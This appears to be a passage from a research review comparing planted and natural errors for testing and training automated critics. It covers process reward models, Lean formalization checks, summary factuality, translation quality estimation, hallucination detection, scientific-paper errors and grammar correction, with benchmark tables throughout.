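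| QwQ-32B-Preview | 63.6 | 78.7 | 71.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 61.1 | 48.0 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 57.4 | 52.1 | 45.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 54.4 | 33.4 | 28.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 54.2 | 33.8 | 26.6 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 47.0 | 29.5 | 31.5 |

Planted and natural errors rank the nine models quite similarly. Of the 36 pairs of models, PRMBench puts 32 in the same order as the natural errors on ProcessBench's MATH problems, which are the closest match because PRM800K also uses MATH. Across all of ProcessBench, 30 pairs are in the same order. The planted errors were good enough to separate the strong models from the weak ones.

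Scores on planted errors were a less reliable guide to scores on natural errors among the strongest models. QwQ-32B-Preview scores 3 points below GPT-4o on the planted errors in PRMBench but 15 points above it on natural errors in MATH problems. GPT-4o planted the PRMBench errors, so it may have detected them more easily, though nobody seems to have tested this. Skywork-PRM-7B is less than 2 points behind GPT-4o on planted errors but about 20 points behind on all of ProcessBench, which also includes problems harder than those in MATH.

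The benchmarks differ in more than the origin of their errors. *GPRM* (2026) explains that PRMBench requires finding all the faulty steps, and ProcessBench only the earliest. PRMBench also counts redundant and circular steps as errors, but the ranking stays the same, with one tie, if we use only its scores for unsound steps.

Errors also tend to come later in PRMBench than natural errors do. The first error is at step 7.8 on average, in solutions that average 13.4 steps, whereas many of the natural errors in MATH solutions are in the first four steps. Song and colleagues found that some process reward models, including Math-Shepherd, did better on later steps, so the planted errors may have been easier for those models to detect because of their position.

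There are two reasons for some caution about the data. In another table, Song and colleagues give a score of 36.2 for what appears to be the same Skywork-PRM-7B. With that score, it would drop to last place, and only 28 of the 36 pairs would be in the same order as on MATH problems. Some models may also have been trained on the original solutions. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) leaves models trained on PRM800K out of its PRMBench comparison for this reason.

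Song and colleagues also compared PRMBench with a more common test of process reward models, in which each model picks the best of eight solutions. The correlation between the models' rankings on the two tests was close to zero (−0.05, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse). They conclude that models can be good at picking right answers but bad at finding faulty steps. That may well be true, but the seven models all picked the right answer between 72.7% and 75.1% of the time. These scores are so close that the order could be mostly chance, so the low correlation is weak evidence about whether planted errors are realistic.

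### Training on corrupted solutions

We can't tell from rankings whether planted errors are useful for training. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, report encouraging results with a careful way of planting them. They start with a chain of symbolic reasoning that a program can check, change one step, and recalculate the later steps from it. The program confirms that the changed step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, and they then translate the whole chain into ordinary language.

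Like recalculating the steps after the planted 218, this avoids the stray numbers that simple edits leave behind. Training on these chains made process reward models better at choosing among eight solutions to logic problems, and Chi and Wang describe the transfer to mathematics as preliminary. But the planted step is still designed not to follow from the earlier steps. A misconception such as the false cosine identity doesn't follow from them either, but it has a plausible reason behind it. Recalculating the later steps doesn't give the planted step such a reason.

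*Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) also reports a favourable result, from outside mathematics. It describes a method for judging which steps in a chain of reasoning are true. The researchers developed the method mainly on artificially corrupted chains, then tested it on chains that Qwen3-4B had written in response to logic and common-sense questions. It still had a strong advantage over a baseline that learned from examples in its prompt. GPT-4.1 labelled the natural errors, so the test could have missed errors that GPT-4.1 overlooked. The result is stronger evidence for the method in general than for any particular detector trained on corrupted chains.

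*FormalRx* (Wang, Huang et al., 2026) provides the most useful numbers because it compares trained models with untrained versions of the same models on both planted and natural errors. The models check translations of mathematical statements into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. A translation can be valid Lean but mean something different from the original statement. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0.

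Wang and colleagues started with 17,825 correct translations and had Claude Sonnet 4 plant errors of 28 kinds. They discarded versions that Lean rejected, and had Claude label the remaining errors again to check their type. They then trained three Qwen3 models on the data. Their published precision, recall and accuracy imply the following balanced accuracies, before and after training:

| Model | Planted errors | Natural errors, ConsistencyCheck | Natural errors, EPLA |
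|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52% → 81% | 58% → 67% | 55% → 66% |
| Qwen3-4B | 51% → 80% | 62% → 68% | 61% → 63% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61% → 83% | 66% → 69% | 64% → 64% |

The smallest model gained 29 points on planted errors and about 10 on each natural set, so roughly a third of the gain carried over. The largest model gained 22 points on planted errors but only 3 on ConsistencyCheck and none on EPLA. Training on planted errors therefore seems to have taught the smallest model useful skills that the largest mostly already had.

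The F1 scores that Wang and colleagues emphasise make the failure to transfer easy to overlook, because the gains on planted and natural errors look similar. Training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 from 0.833 to 0.881 on planted errors, and from 0.565 to 0.596 on ConsistencyCheck, where only about a third of the statements are faulty. But three quarters of the statements in the planted-error test are faulty, so a detector that rejected everything would score about 0.86 on it.

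Some of the large gain on planted errors may come from learning to recognise Claude's edits rather than from a better understanding of mathematics. Claude had edited every faulty statement and none of the correct ones. Training reduced the larger model's false alarms on correct statements from about 66% to 18%, and this could be partly because it had learned that difference. A set of harmless edits would have helped to test this.

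ConsistencyCheck contains mistakes that experts found in MiniF2F and ProofNet, two benchmarks whose formal statements people mostly wrote by hand. Many of its errors are therefore probably human, and may differ from those of a model that translates statements automatically. The formal source of EPLA has known quality problems, so some of EPLA's labels may be wrong. Neither set gives the type or location of an error, and the test covered only the overall verdict. Wang and colleagues say they need broader tests on natural errors before they can claim the method is robust.

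Claude Sonnet 4, which planted the errors, reached a balanced accuracy of about 80% on ConsistencyCheck without special training, compared with 69% for the best of the trained models. On this evidence, a team that can afford to use Claude Sonnet 4 as its critic would do better with it than with a small model trained on the errors it plants.

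## Testing transfer in summaries, translations and factual prose

A team can check a program by running it, or a solution by comparing it with a known answer. Summaries, translations and factual answers rarely allow such checks, so their labels depend much more on human judgement. A critic may therefore score lower on natural errors in prose partly because people disagree about what those errors are.

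### A swapped name and two merged facts

Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, give an example of an error by a model that summarizes news. The table shows it next to a correct sentence and an error that a simple rule could plant by replacing one place name with another:

| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Correct | Two Delaware boys are in critical condition at the hospital after a trip to the US Virgin Islands. |
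| Planted error | Two Delaware boys are in critical condition at the hospital after a trip to **Delaware**. |
| Natural error | Two Delaware boys are in critical condition **at the US Virgin Islands**. |

A checker can find the planted error by comparing place names with the article. In the natural error, both names are correct and refer to places in the story. The summarizer merged two facts, where the boys are and where they had been, so a checker has to work out whether the islands are their current or earlier location.

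The boundaries of the natural error are also unclear. One reader might mark "at", another "at the US Virgin Islands", and a third might say that the real fault is the missing hospital. Belikova and Rykov measured such disagreement in the English part of Mu-SHROOM, where about 11 people each marked the false passages in the same 154 model outputs. They compared each person's marks with those most of the others had made. The F1 score was 0.65 for overlapping characters but 0.29 for passages with exactly the same boundaries.

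A planting rule, by contrast, records exactly which words it changed. A critic whose marks overlap with planted errors at 0.90 and with natural ones at 0.65 may be locating the natural errors about as well as a person would. In a fairer comparison, people would also mark the planted errors, without being told what the rule changed. More lenient scoring doesn't fully solve the problem. Belikova and Rykov propose a score that accepts any mark inside the labelled passage, but they show that a critic could get a perfect score by marking a single character in each passage.

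Omissions are harder still, because the summary has no faulty words to mark. Saunders and colleagues asked labelers to support their criticisms with quotations. A criticism about accuracy needed a quotation from the summary, but one about missing information needed only a quotation from the source. Most of the critiques their model wrote were about missing information. Deleting a sentence from a summary by rule creates an omission, but the rule provides no way to determine whether a reader would have needed that sentence.

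People may disagree about whether a summary contains an error. Suppose an article says that a minister resigned the day after losing a vote, and the summary says that she resigned *because* she lost it. Some readers would accept the inference and others wouldn't. Goyal and Durrett note that each group of annotators judges such cases differently. When the two of them labelled the same 50 summaries, they agreed on which passages were wrong 74% of the time.

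### Summary checkers trained on rule-made errors

Despite these difficulties, researchers have compared planted and natural errors in summaries for longer than in most other kinds of text. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a checker called FactCC entirely on examples generated by rules. They introduced errors into sentences from CNN and Daily Mail articles by swapping a name, number or pronoun, or by adding or removing a "not". The correct examples included paraphrases, made by translating sentences into another language and back, so that not every edited sentence was wrong. The researchers also repeated or deleted random words in the examples to prepare the checker for the clumsy wording of real summarizers.

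The researchers chose these rules after studying real summarizers' mistakes, which mostly involved wrong names, numbers and pronouns. They then tested FactCC on 503 sentences from ten summarizers. They labelled the sentences themselves because crowd workers had disagreed too often.

FactCC, which was trained on planted errors, had a balanced accuracy of 74%. The same underlying model scored about 52%, barely better than guessing, after training on large human-labelled datasets for two related tasks, inference and fact-checking. Errors planted in the right kind of text were therefore more useful training data than human labels for a related task.

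To find out how much skill was lost between planted and real errors, Goyal and Durrett tested checkers on both. They used FactCC's rules as well as a subtler method, in which a model writes several paraphrases of a correct summary and the tenth-best counts as wrong. They also added a second news collection, XSum, whose one-sentence summaries reuse much less of the article's wording. The table gives the balanced accuracy of a checker that judges each grammatical link between two words, such as the link between a verb and its subject:

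| Training data | New planted errors | Real summarizer errors |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail, rules | 95.4% | 76.7% |
| CNN/Daily Mail, paraphrases | 97.3% | 72.1% |
| XSum, rules | 94.3% | 51.2% |
| XSum, paraphrases | 97.1% | 53.0% |
| XSum, human-labelled real errors | – | 78.7% |

On XSum, training on planted errors barely improved the checker's ability to detect real ones. Bad labels are unlikely to be the cause, because a checker of the same design did much better on the same 500 test summaries after training on 2,000 human-labelled examples (last row). The planted training sets were at least 20 times as large.

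Some of that advantage came from the detail of the human labels, which marked the individual words that were wrong. A similar checker that learned only which summaries were wrong scored 70.9%, still well above the 51% to 54% scored by every checker trained on planted XSum errors.

Differences between the planted and real errors probably explain much of the failure. Goyal and Durrett found that 60% of the errors a summarizer called BART made on XSum introduced information that wasn't in the article. FactCC's swaps take the new name or number from the same article, so they don't teach a checker to notice invented ones. In the CNN/Daily Mail summaries, most errors came from compressing or merging sentences, as in the example of the two boys. The rules imitated these badly too, because almost all the errors they planted about who did what came from swapping pronouns.

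The drop from 95% to 77% on CNN/Daily Mail is harder to interpret because planting was not the only difference between the two sets of errors. The task and the news source were the same, but the planted errors were in edited human writing and had automatic labels, while the real ones were in model-written summaries and had human labels.

Natural training data from the wrong domain didn't help much either. The best checker trained on human-labelled XSum errors scored 55.9% on CNN/Daily Mail, about 21 points below the one trained on rule-planted errors in CNN/Daily Mail text. But within XSum, checkers worked about equally well whether or not their training data included errors from the summarizer under test. So a team may not need to collect natural errors from every generator, as long as the generators make similar mistakes. All the summarizers in that experiment were trained on XSum, which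 probably made their mistakes more alike.

During training, the checker's accuracy on planted CNN/Daily Mail errors rose steadily, while its accuracy on real ones went up and down. A team that used only planted errors to decide when to stop training could easily have chosen a version that was poor at finding real errors. Goyal and Durrett avoided this by choosing a version with a human-labelled validation set.

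Later projects made training data in other ways. *Falsesum* (2022) argues that FactCC does well mainly on easy cases, where correct summaries copy from the article and wrong ones don't. It trains a model to fill in parts of a summary with errors. *TrueTeacher* (2023) instead has a large language model label summaries that other models wrote. The errors are therefore natural, but the quality of the labels depends on the accuracy of the labelling model.

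### When summarizers improve

Natural errors can also be misleading if they come from outdated models. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) combined nine human-labelled collections and sorted the summaries by the age of the model that wrote them. On CNN/Daily Mail, nine checkers averaged 73% balanced accuracy on summaries from the oldest models, 67% on those from early Transformers and 60% on those from the newest group, which included BART. The checker that did best on the oldest summaries fell from 80% on those to 62% on the newest.

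The researchers' explanation for the drop is that the oldest summarizers made obvious mistakes, such as repeating text. Training on planted errors can't be the whole reason, because accuracy also fell by 8 to 23 points for four checkers that simply prompted ChatGPT. On XSum, newer summarizers weren't consistently harder to check.

Tang and colleagues also show how much the results depend on who labels the errors. Two of the collections, XSumFaith and FRANK, label the same XSum summaries, but their proportions of each error type differ greatly. Some of the difference comes from translating both sets of labels into one list of types, but the two projects also gave opposite verdicts on 98 summaries. A team that compared its own labels for planted errors with published labels for natural ones could easily mistake such differences for an effect of planting.

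Even if errors were labelled consistently, the mix of errors to imitate would differ between datasets. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) reports that the most common errors were wrong entities and unclear references on CNN/Daily Mail, and information from outside the article and wrong entities on XSum. The summarizers are all very old now, so neither mix is a good guide to the mistakes of current models.

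### Critiques of honest and misleading summaries

Saunders and colleagues ran the best-matched comparison of natural and deliberate flaws in prose. They collected three summaries for each question about a text. Their model wrote one, a labeler wrote another honestly, and the same labeler wrote a third with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. Six other people, none of whom had seen the text before, then looked for flaws. For each summary, one person worked alone and another could see eight critiques by the model.

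The task, source text and reviewing procedure were the same for natural and deliberate flaws, but the severity probably differed. The labelers who wrote misleading summaries were aiming for severe flaws, whereas the model's critiques mostly helped people find less severe ones.

The critiques led people to report more faults in all three kinds of summary. For model-written summaries, the share in which people reported any fault rose 24 points, from 54% to 78%. For misleading summaries, the gain in finding the intended flaws was 18 points. We can't tell from these gains whether the critiques helped more with natural flaws or with deliberate ones, because reporting any fault is much easier than finding a particular one. The 18-point gain is also uncertain, with a 95% range of about 4 to 32 points if the estimates with and without critiques are treated as independent.

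The misleading summaries did help show that people weren't simply accepting more bad criticism. The writers of these summaries judged 73% of the criticisms valid when people had no help and 71% when they did, while the number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 without help to 0.96 with it. This also makes the result for model-written summaries more believable, because it came from the same critic and the same pool of labelers.

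However, the critic hadn't trained on deliberate flaws, so the experiment shows that skill learned on natural flaws can help people find deliberate ones. A team that plans to train on planted errors needs to know whether skill also transfers from deliberate flaws to natural ones.

### Synthetic errors in translation

A quality estimation model predicts how good a translation is without a reference translation. Its training data are expensive because annotators must understand both languages, so researchers often use synthetic errors. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), on translation from Sinhala to English, describes an influential method that Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2021. They damaged good sentences and had a language model rebuild them, which produced fluent sentences with the wrong meaning. A detector then learned to label the wrong words.

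Guerreiro and colleagues objected in 2023 that these errors are fundamentally different from the worst failures of real translation systems. A real system may repeat a phrase over and over, or write text that has little or nothing to do with the source. A detector trained only on rebuilt sentences may miss these failures. The objection is weaker for ordinary mistranslations, where only a few words are wrong.

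*Alleviating Distribution Shift in Synthetic Data for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2025) tries to make synthetic data more like real translations. It compares its method with two earlier ones: InstructScore, which prompts GPT-4 to write examples with labelled errors, and MQMQE, which gets them from a translation model. The researchers trained the same kind of quality estimation model on each set of synthetic data, which is sensible because a stronger model could otherwise make one planting method look better. The amount of data also matters, and InstructScore's published set has only 10,000 examples.

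Automatic labels can also cause a shift. The 2025 method labels its synthetic translations with a program called TERCOM, which looks for the edits that would turn one translation into another. If the reference says "The contract ends in March" and the new translation says "The agreement expires in March", a simple comparison would mark "agreement" and "expires" as errors, although both are fine. A critic trained on uncorrected labels of this kind could learn to flag harmless differences in wording, even if the translations looked completely natural.

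### Requested and spontaneous fabrications

Researchers often call a false or unsupported statement by a language model a hallucination. To build HaluEval, a widely used collection of hallucinations, its makers had ChatGPT generate a variety of false answers and then filtered them for quality, according to *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024). *RAGTruth* (2024) instead collects false statements that models made while trying to answer correctly from a given text. People marked where these statements occur.

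Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, report a very large gap between these kinds of data. A detector that they fine-tuned had an F1 score of 99.6% on HaluEval, but only 66% to 69% on collections of spontaneous hallucinations, including RAGTruth and their own TRIVIA+. But the collections differ in many other ways:

| | HaluEval (questions) | RAGTruth (questions) | TRIVIA+ |
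|---|---|---|---|
| Median length of source text | 321 characters | 1,200 characters | 2,800 characters |
| Number of examples | 20,000 | 989 | 3,224 |
| Share with a hallucination | 50% | 29% | 35% |
| Models that wrote the answers | 1 | 6 | 3 |

Differences in the share of hallucinations can't explain much of the gap. A detector that caught 99.6% of false answers and wrongly flagged 0.4% of correct ones would still have an F1 of about 99.3% if only 29% of answers were false. Source length and the number of training examples could matter a lot more, since a detector has more text to search in TRIVIA+ and far fewer examples to learn from in RAGTruth.

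Even so, a score of 99.6% on HaluEval is suspiciously high. Chen and colleagues point out that a model asked to hallucinate may not do so, and that an answer labelled correct may contain an accidental error. If 2% of HaluEval's labels were wrong for these reasons, a detector that checked the facts would disagree with about 2% of the labels. The score therefore means either that the labels are almost perfect or that the detector has learned to recognise how ChatGPT writes when asked to make things up. The second explanation fits better with plots in which Chen and colleagues used a language model to place similar answers close together. HaluEval's false answers formed a separate group, while spontaneous hallucinations were mixed in with correct answers.

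TRIVIA+ isn't a random sample of natural errors either. To find more hallucinations, the researchers chose questions on which a large model's answer shared few words with the known answer, then had two other models answer the same questions. The errors are still spontaneous, but they may differ in frequency and kind from errors in ordinary use.

*HalluDial* (2024) offers a closer comparison than the one between HaluEval and RAGTruth because its requested and spontaneous hallucinations come from the same task, dialogue. Most of the models it tested were better at detecting the requested ones, and so was HalluJudge, a detector trained for the benchmark. The researchers suggest that spontaneous hallucinations are more varied and complex. However, the two parts of the benchmark may also differ in topic or difficulty.

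An even better test would have one model answer the same questions twice, once normally and once with an instruction to include a false statement. People would then label both sets of answers without knowing which was which. If a detector still did much better on the requested errors, differences in source length or labelling could not explain the gap.

Planted false statements can still be useful for training. The best detector in *HalluPeer* was trained only on planted statements, yet it found substantially more of the genuine false statements in peer reviews than untrained models did. It also flagged many clean reviews, so the comparison would be more convincing at equal false alarm rates.

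### Errors in scientific papers

*FLAWS* (2025) tests whether models can find errors that other models have inserted into scientific papers, using 713 paper-error pairs. SPOT, which *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced, contains real errors that either the authors or a retraction notice confirmed. The two datasets differ too much to be used for comparing planted and natural errors.

Many SPOT errors are in images, such as duplicated figures, so a model that reads only the text would miss them. The errors were also serious enough to lead to corrections or retractions, and the papers' authors had overlooked them at first. In FLAWS, errors planted by GPT-5 were generally harder for models to identify than those planted by Gemini 2.5 Pro, so using a different model to plant errors could widen or narrow any gap between FLAWS and SPOT.

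The labels also have different weaknesses. Some insertions in FLAWS may not be errors, so the test may understate recall by counting a miss when a critic rightly overlooks one. In SPOT, an author's note may not mention every result that an error affects, and a paper can contain smaller errors that nobody recorded. The test would count a correct report of one of these as a false alarm, so it may understate precision.

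Scores on SPOT have also risen quickly. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) tested newer models on SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers with faulty equations or proofs. It gives 21.1% as the best result from the original study and reports that a single call to a newer model finds more than half of the errors. A higher score on FLAWS today than on SPOT in 2025 could therefore reflect a better model, so a comparison has to use the same model on both.

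The newer result also has some limitations. Every paper in the test had a known error, so the detection rate doesn't show how often the model would criticise a sound proof. Another language model decided whether each report had identified the right error. Some models may also have seen a retraction notice during training, which would make the error easier to find.

Researchers could make a much fairer comparison using SPOT's papers. They could correct a known error in a proof, plant another of the same type in the corrected version, and give both faulty versions to the same critic. The subject, length and surrounding argument would be almost identical. Experts would still have to confirm that the correction works and that the planted error invalidates the proof.

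## What grammar correction learned about realistic errors

A program that corrects learners' grammar trains on pairs of faulty and corrected sentences. Such pairs are scarce because people have to write the corrections. Clean text is plentiful, so researchers have planted errors in it since at least 2006. They compare these "artificial errors" with the real ones in learner corpora, which are collections of learners' writing with corrections.

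Most of the scores below are F0.5, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* but gives precision more weight:

F0.5 = 1.25*PR* / (0.25*P* + *R*).

A corrector with a precision of 60% and a recall of 30% scores 50. If the two figures were swapped, it would score 33.

### Four ways to spoil a sentence

The table shows what four planting methods might do to "There were a lot of sheep."

| Method | Result |
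|---|---|
| Random deletion and substitution | There window a lot sheep. |
| Confusion sets with learner frequencies | There were a lot from sheep. |
| Model trained to write faulty sentences | There was a lot of sheep. |
| The same, with a tag for noun inflection | There were a lot of sheeps. |

The last result is an actual output printed in Stahlberg and Kumar (2021), *Synthetic Data Generation for Grammatical Error Correction with Tagged Corruption Models*. The others are illustrations.

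**Random edits** need no learner data, but they seldom look like anything a person would write. A common refinement is to replace a word with one of a spellchecker's suggestions for it, so "sheep" might become "sheet". Cotet, Ruseti and Dascalu (2020), in *Neural Grammatical Error Correction for Romanian*, aimed to change about 15% of the words. They replaced 70% of the chosen words with a spellchecker suggestion, deleted 10%, swapped 10% with a neighbour and inserted a random word after the remaining 10%. They also misspelled some words.

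**Confusion sets** list the words that writers use by mistake in place of a given word. If learners who need "of" write "from" 2% of the time, an error-planting program changes 2% of correct uses of "of" to "from". Early programs of this kind handled only a few types of error, such as prepositions or noun number, according to *Artificial Error Generation with Machine Translation and Syntactic Patterns* (2017).

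**A trained corruption model** learns to turn corrected sentences back into the learners' faulty versions, and can then corrupt any clean text. The 2017 paper did this with statistical translation software, to cover all types of error at once. *Grammatical Error Generation Based on Translated Fragments* (Sjöblom, Creutz and Vahtola, 2021) instead machine-translated pieces of sentences to imitate the phrasing of people writing in a second language.

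Tags specify which type of error the corruption model should make. Stahlberg and Kumar found that without tags, such models tend to make simple errors. They labelled their training pairs with ERRANT, a program that sorts corrections into 25 types. Given the sheep sentence and a determiner tag, their model writes "There were lot of sheep", and with a pronoun tag it writes "It was a lot of sheep". A team can choose how often to use each tag, for example by matching the frequencies measured in real errors. However, several of the 25 outputs that Stahlberg and Kumar print, such as "There were many sheep", are correct, so a corrector trained on them could learn to change text that needs no correction.

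### Errors from Wikipedia against artificial ones

Cahill, Madnani and colleagues (2013), in *Robust Systems for Preposition Error Correction Using Wikipedia Revisions*, compared real and artificial errors in preposition choice. They searched 289 million revisions of Wikipedia articles for edits that replaced one preposition with another, and found over a million. They trained the same kind of classifier either on these corrections or on clean text with errors planted at the same frequencies. They repeated this with Lang-8, a website where native speakers correct learners' journals.

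The tests came from three sources with very different error rates. Learners had chosen the wrong preposition 8.7% of the time in exam scripts (the FCE corpus) and 1.3% of the time in essays by students in Singapore (NUCLE). In a set of research papers the rate was 4.8%. The table gives F-scores, with all the artificial errors planted in the same news and school texts:

| Training data | Exam scripts | Student essays | Research papers |
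|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text without errors | 24.7 | 4.3 | 9.7 |
| Real errors from Lang-8 | 38.2 | 8.2 | 24.0 |
| Artificial errors, Lang-8 frequencies | 45.4 | 18.0 | 25.2 |
| Real errors from Wikipedia | 33.6 | 26.4 | 36.8 |
| Artificial errors, Wikipedia frequencies | 34.4 | 23.4 | 32.8 |

Classifiers trained on artificial errors based on Lang-8 did better on all three tests than classifiers trained on the real Lang-8 errors. The artificial errors can hardly have been more realistic than the real ones, but the artificial set had about 50 times as many prepositions, and 12% of them were wrong, compared with 41% in the Lang-8 data. A classifier trained on the Lang-8 data changed prepositions too often in essays that contained few errors.

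The Wikipedia comparison is fairer because both training sets had about 7 million prepositions. Training on real errors gave better results on two tests and slightly worse results on the third. Cahill and colleagues consider the two training sets equally good, which is reasonable given that the student essays contained only 125 errors and the research papers 81. For an error as simple as a wrong preposition, copying how often people confuse each pair of words seems to provide most of what is needed to train a classifier.

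How common the errors were in the training data mattered at least as much as where they came from. When Cahill and colleagues varied the share of wrong prepositions from 1% to 50%, scores rose and then fell. They fell steeply on the student essays, where errors were rare, and more gently for classifiers trained on artificial errors.

### Two planting methods with different strengths

In a 2019 competition, the two best teams planted errors in different ways. One used spellchecker suggestions, much as the Romanian project did. The other extracted edits from a small corrected sample of learners' writing and applied them in reverse. Where it had no edit for a word, it sometimes changed a noun's number, a verb's form or a preposition.

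The teams' models and training data also differed, so White and Rozovskaya (2020), in *A Comparative Study of Synthetic Data Generation Methods for Grammatical Error Correction*, tested both methods with the same model and the same news text. They took the learners' edits from 2,000 sentences of W&I+LOCNESS, a corpus of learner and student writing, and used another part of that corpus as one of their two tests:

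| Training data (tokens) | W&I+LOCNESS, spellchecker | W&I+LOCNESS, learner edits | FCE, spellchecker | FCE, learner edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million artificial | 22.3 | 25.1 | 28.8 | 22.4 |
| 500 million artificial | 26.9 | 31.0 | 30.0 | 26.0 |
| 50 million artificial, 0.6 million real from W&I+LOCNESS | 32.9 | 35.9 | 32.5 | 32.1 |
| 50 million artificial, 14 million real from four corpora | 40.5 | 42.2 | 44.9 | 44.4 |

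With artificial data alone, the method based on learners' edits did better on only one of the tests, although it sounds more realistic. The scores for individual error types largely explain this. On W&I+LOCNESS, the spellchecker method scored 63 on spelling errors and the learner-edit method scored 7. The learner-edit method scored higher on verb tense (20 against 7) and noun number (26 against 13). Spelling errors are about twice as common in the FCE test, which favours the spellchecker method.

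An ordinary spellchecker could fill most of that gap. With 500 million artificial tokens, running the spellchecker before the corrector raised the learner-edit method's FCE score from 26.0 to 34.2, but raised the other method's only from 30.0 to 30.4. Before planting every type of error, a team could check whether an existing tool already catches some of them.

Adding real errors improved scores much more than adding more artificial ones. Another 450 million artificial tokens raised the two W&I+LOCNESS scores by 5 and 6 points, while 0.6 million real tokens raised them by about 11 each. The real sentences came from the same corpus as the W&I+LOCNESS test, which must have helped. But they also raised the FCE scores by 4 and 10 points, compared with 1 and 4 for the extra artificial text.

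### Does the mix of errors have to match?

Stahlberg and Kumar tested tags in an unusually clean experiment. They started with a corrector that already worked fairly well and about 60,000 corrected learner sentences. They kept the corrected versions and changed only the faulty ones paired with them, so every corrector trained on the same correct text:

| Faulty versions used for training | F0.5 |
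|---|---|
| None (starting corrector) | 33.7 |
| Artificial, without tags | 42.4 |
| Artificial, with tags in the target mix | 48.0 |
| The learners' own | 50.4 |

Artificial errors without tags produced 52% of the improvement that real errors did, and those with tags produced 86%. The second figure is probably a little high, because it comes from the best of 15 tagged settings and because Stahlberg and Kumar took the target mix from the set they tested on.

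Tags also helped only one of the two kinds of corruption model. They raised the score from 40.5 to between 42.7 and 48.0 for a model that predicts individual edits and their types, but lowered it from 42.4 to between 37.5 and 39.4 for one that writes out the whole faulty sentence. A team that adds tags should therefore check that they help its own model.

The method of assigning tags to sentences also mattered. One method made the resulting errors as probable as possible under the corruption model while keeping the target mix. Another drew a tag at random for each sentence. In the best setting, the random method scored 48.0 and the optimised one 42.7. Stahlberg and Kumar suspect that the optimised errors were duller and more systematic. Errors that are very probable under a model may be realistic, but a training set made up of them can lack variety.

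Stahlberg and Kumar then tried to adapt the corrector to particular groups of writers. Native speakers make more punctuation and spelling errors than learners and fewer determiner errors. The corrector scored 42.9 on native writing when the artificial errors followed the native mix, 38.0 to 39.1 when they followed three learner mixes, and 42.1 with real errors from a mostly different population. They conclude that the right mix is crucial for adapting a corrector to a group of writers.

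Their other results make that less certain. The native mix also gave the best artificial data for all three groups of learners. On intermediate learners' writing it scored 49.2, while the mix measured on intermediate learners scored 46.0. The native mix evidently helped for some reason other than matching the writers' errors. Each test set had only about 500 sentences, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

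Matching the exact mix of error types hardly mattered for large-scale pre-training. Stahlberg and Kumar corrupted 200 million web sentences to pre-train correctors, then trained them further on real errors. With randomly sampled corruptions, the final score was 51.4 without error-type tags, 54.7 with tags that followed the test set's mix, and 54.5 with all 25 types equally common. Most of the benefit therefore came from having many types of error, including those that the untagged model rarely made.

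### Artificial errors first, real errors last

Researchers usually train grammar correctors on a large set of artificial errors and then on a smaller set of real ones. The first phase exposes the corrector to many words and sentence structures. The second can correct inaccuracies learned in the first, such as how often each type of error occurs. He and colleagues trained their bug detectors in the same order.

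Htut and Tetreault (2019), in *The Unbearable Weight of Generating Artificial Errors for Grammatical Error Correction*, show what can happen without a final phase on real errors alone. They combined about 1.1 million real sentence pairs with different amounts of artificial data. The table gives the scores of two correctors, a Transformer and a model called PRPN that tries to learn sentence structure, with errors from the same corruption model:

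| Artificial sentences added | Transformer | PRPN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 43.6 |
| 10,000 | 43.9 | 45.4 |
| 100,000 | 45.4 | 43.2 |
| 1 million | 45.5 | 38.6 |
| 2 million | 42.0 | 31.7 |

Both correctors eventually got worse as the artificial errors began to outnumber the real ones. The corruption model had introduced some very odd errors, such as changing "not much better" to "not much downward". Correctors trained on 2 million artificial sentences and no real ones scored at most 12.8.

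The individual figures are noisy, however. Adding 10,000 sentences with errors from a different corruption model lowered the Transformer's score from 36.3 to 20.1, but adding 50,000 raised it to 43.9. Adding 10,000 rule-based errors cut one corrector's score from 35.2 to 6.0. But these made up less than 1% of its training data, so a fault in the training or the data seems at least as likely a cause as unrealistic errors.

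Artificial data helped more when real data was scarce. With only 52,000 real pairs, adding a million artificial sentences raised the Transformer's score from 11.2 to 22.8 and PRPN's from 8.3 to 26.2. With the larger real set, the artificial sentences had lowered PRPN's score. The gains are less useful to a team with little data than they look, because Htut and Tetreault had trained the corruption models on all 1.1 million real pairs, so the artificial errors carried information that such a team wouldn't have.

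A later study avoids this problem. Luhtaru, Purason and colleagues (2024), in *To Err Is Human, but Llamas Can Learn It Too*, fine-tuned Llama 2 models to make errors, using only the real pairs that the correctors would also see. They generated a million artificial pairs for each language, trained correctors on those, and finished with the real pairs. For comparison, they did the same with a million sentences of spellchecker noise:

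| Language | Real sentences | Real errors only | Spellchecker noise first | Learned errors first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian | 8,935 | 67.5 | 68.1 | 70.0 |
| German | 19,237 | 74.3 | 75.9 | 76.8 |
| Ukrainian | 31,038 | 72.1 | 72.9 | 74.1 |

This is some of the best evidence that realism helps, because the learned errors and the noise were compared using the same amount of artificial data and the same order of training. The learned errors added 2.0 to 2.4 points and the noise added 0.6 to 1.5. The difference was statistically significant for Estonian and German. Encouragingly, Llama 2 could learn to make useful errors from fewer than 9,000 examples, though it had already learned a lot about language in pre-training.

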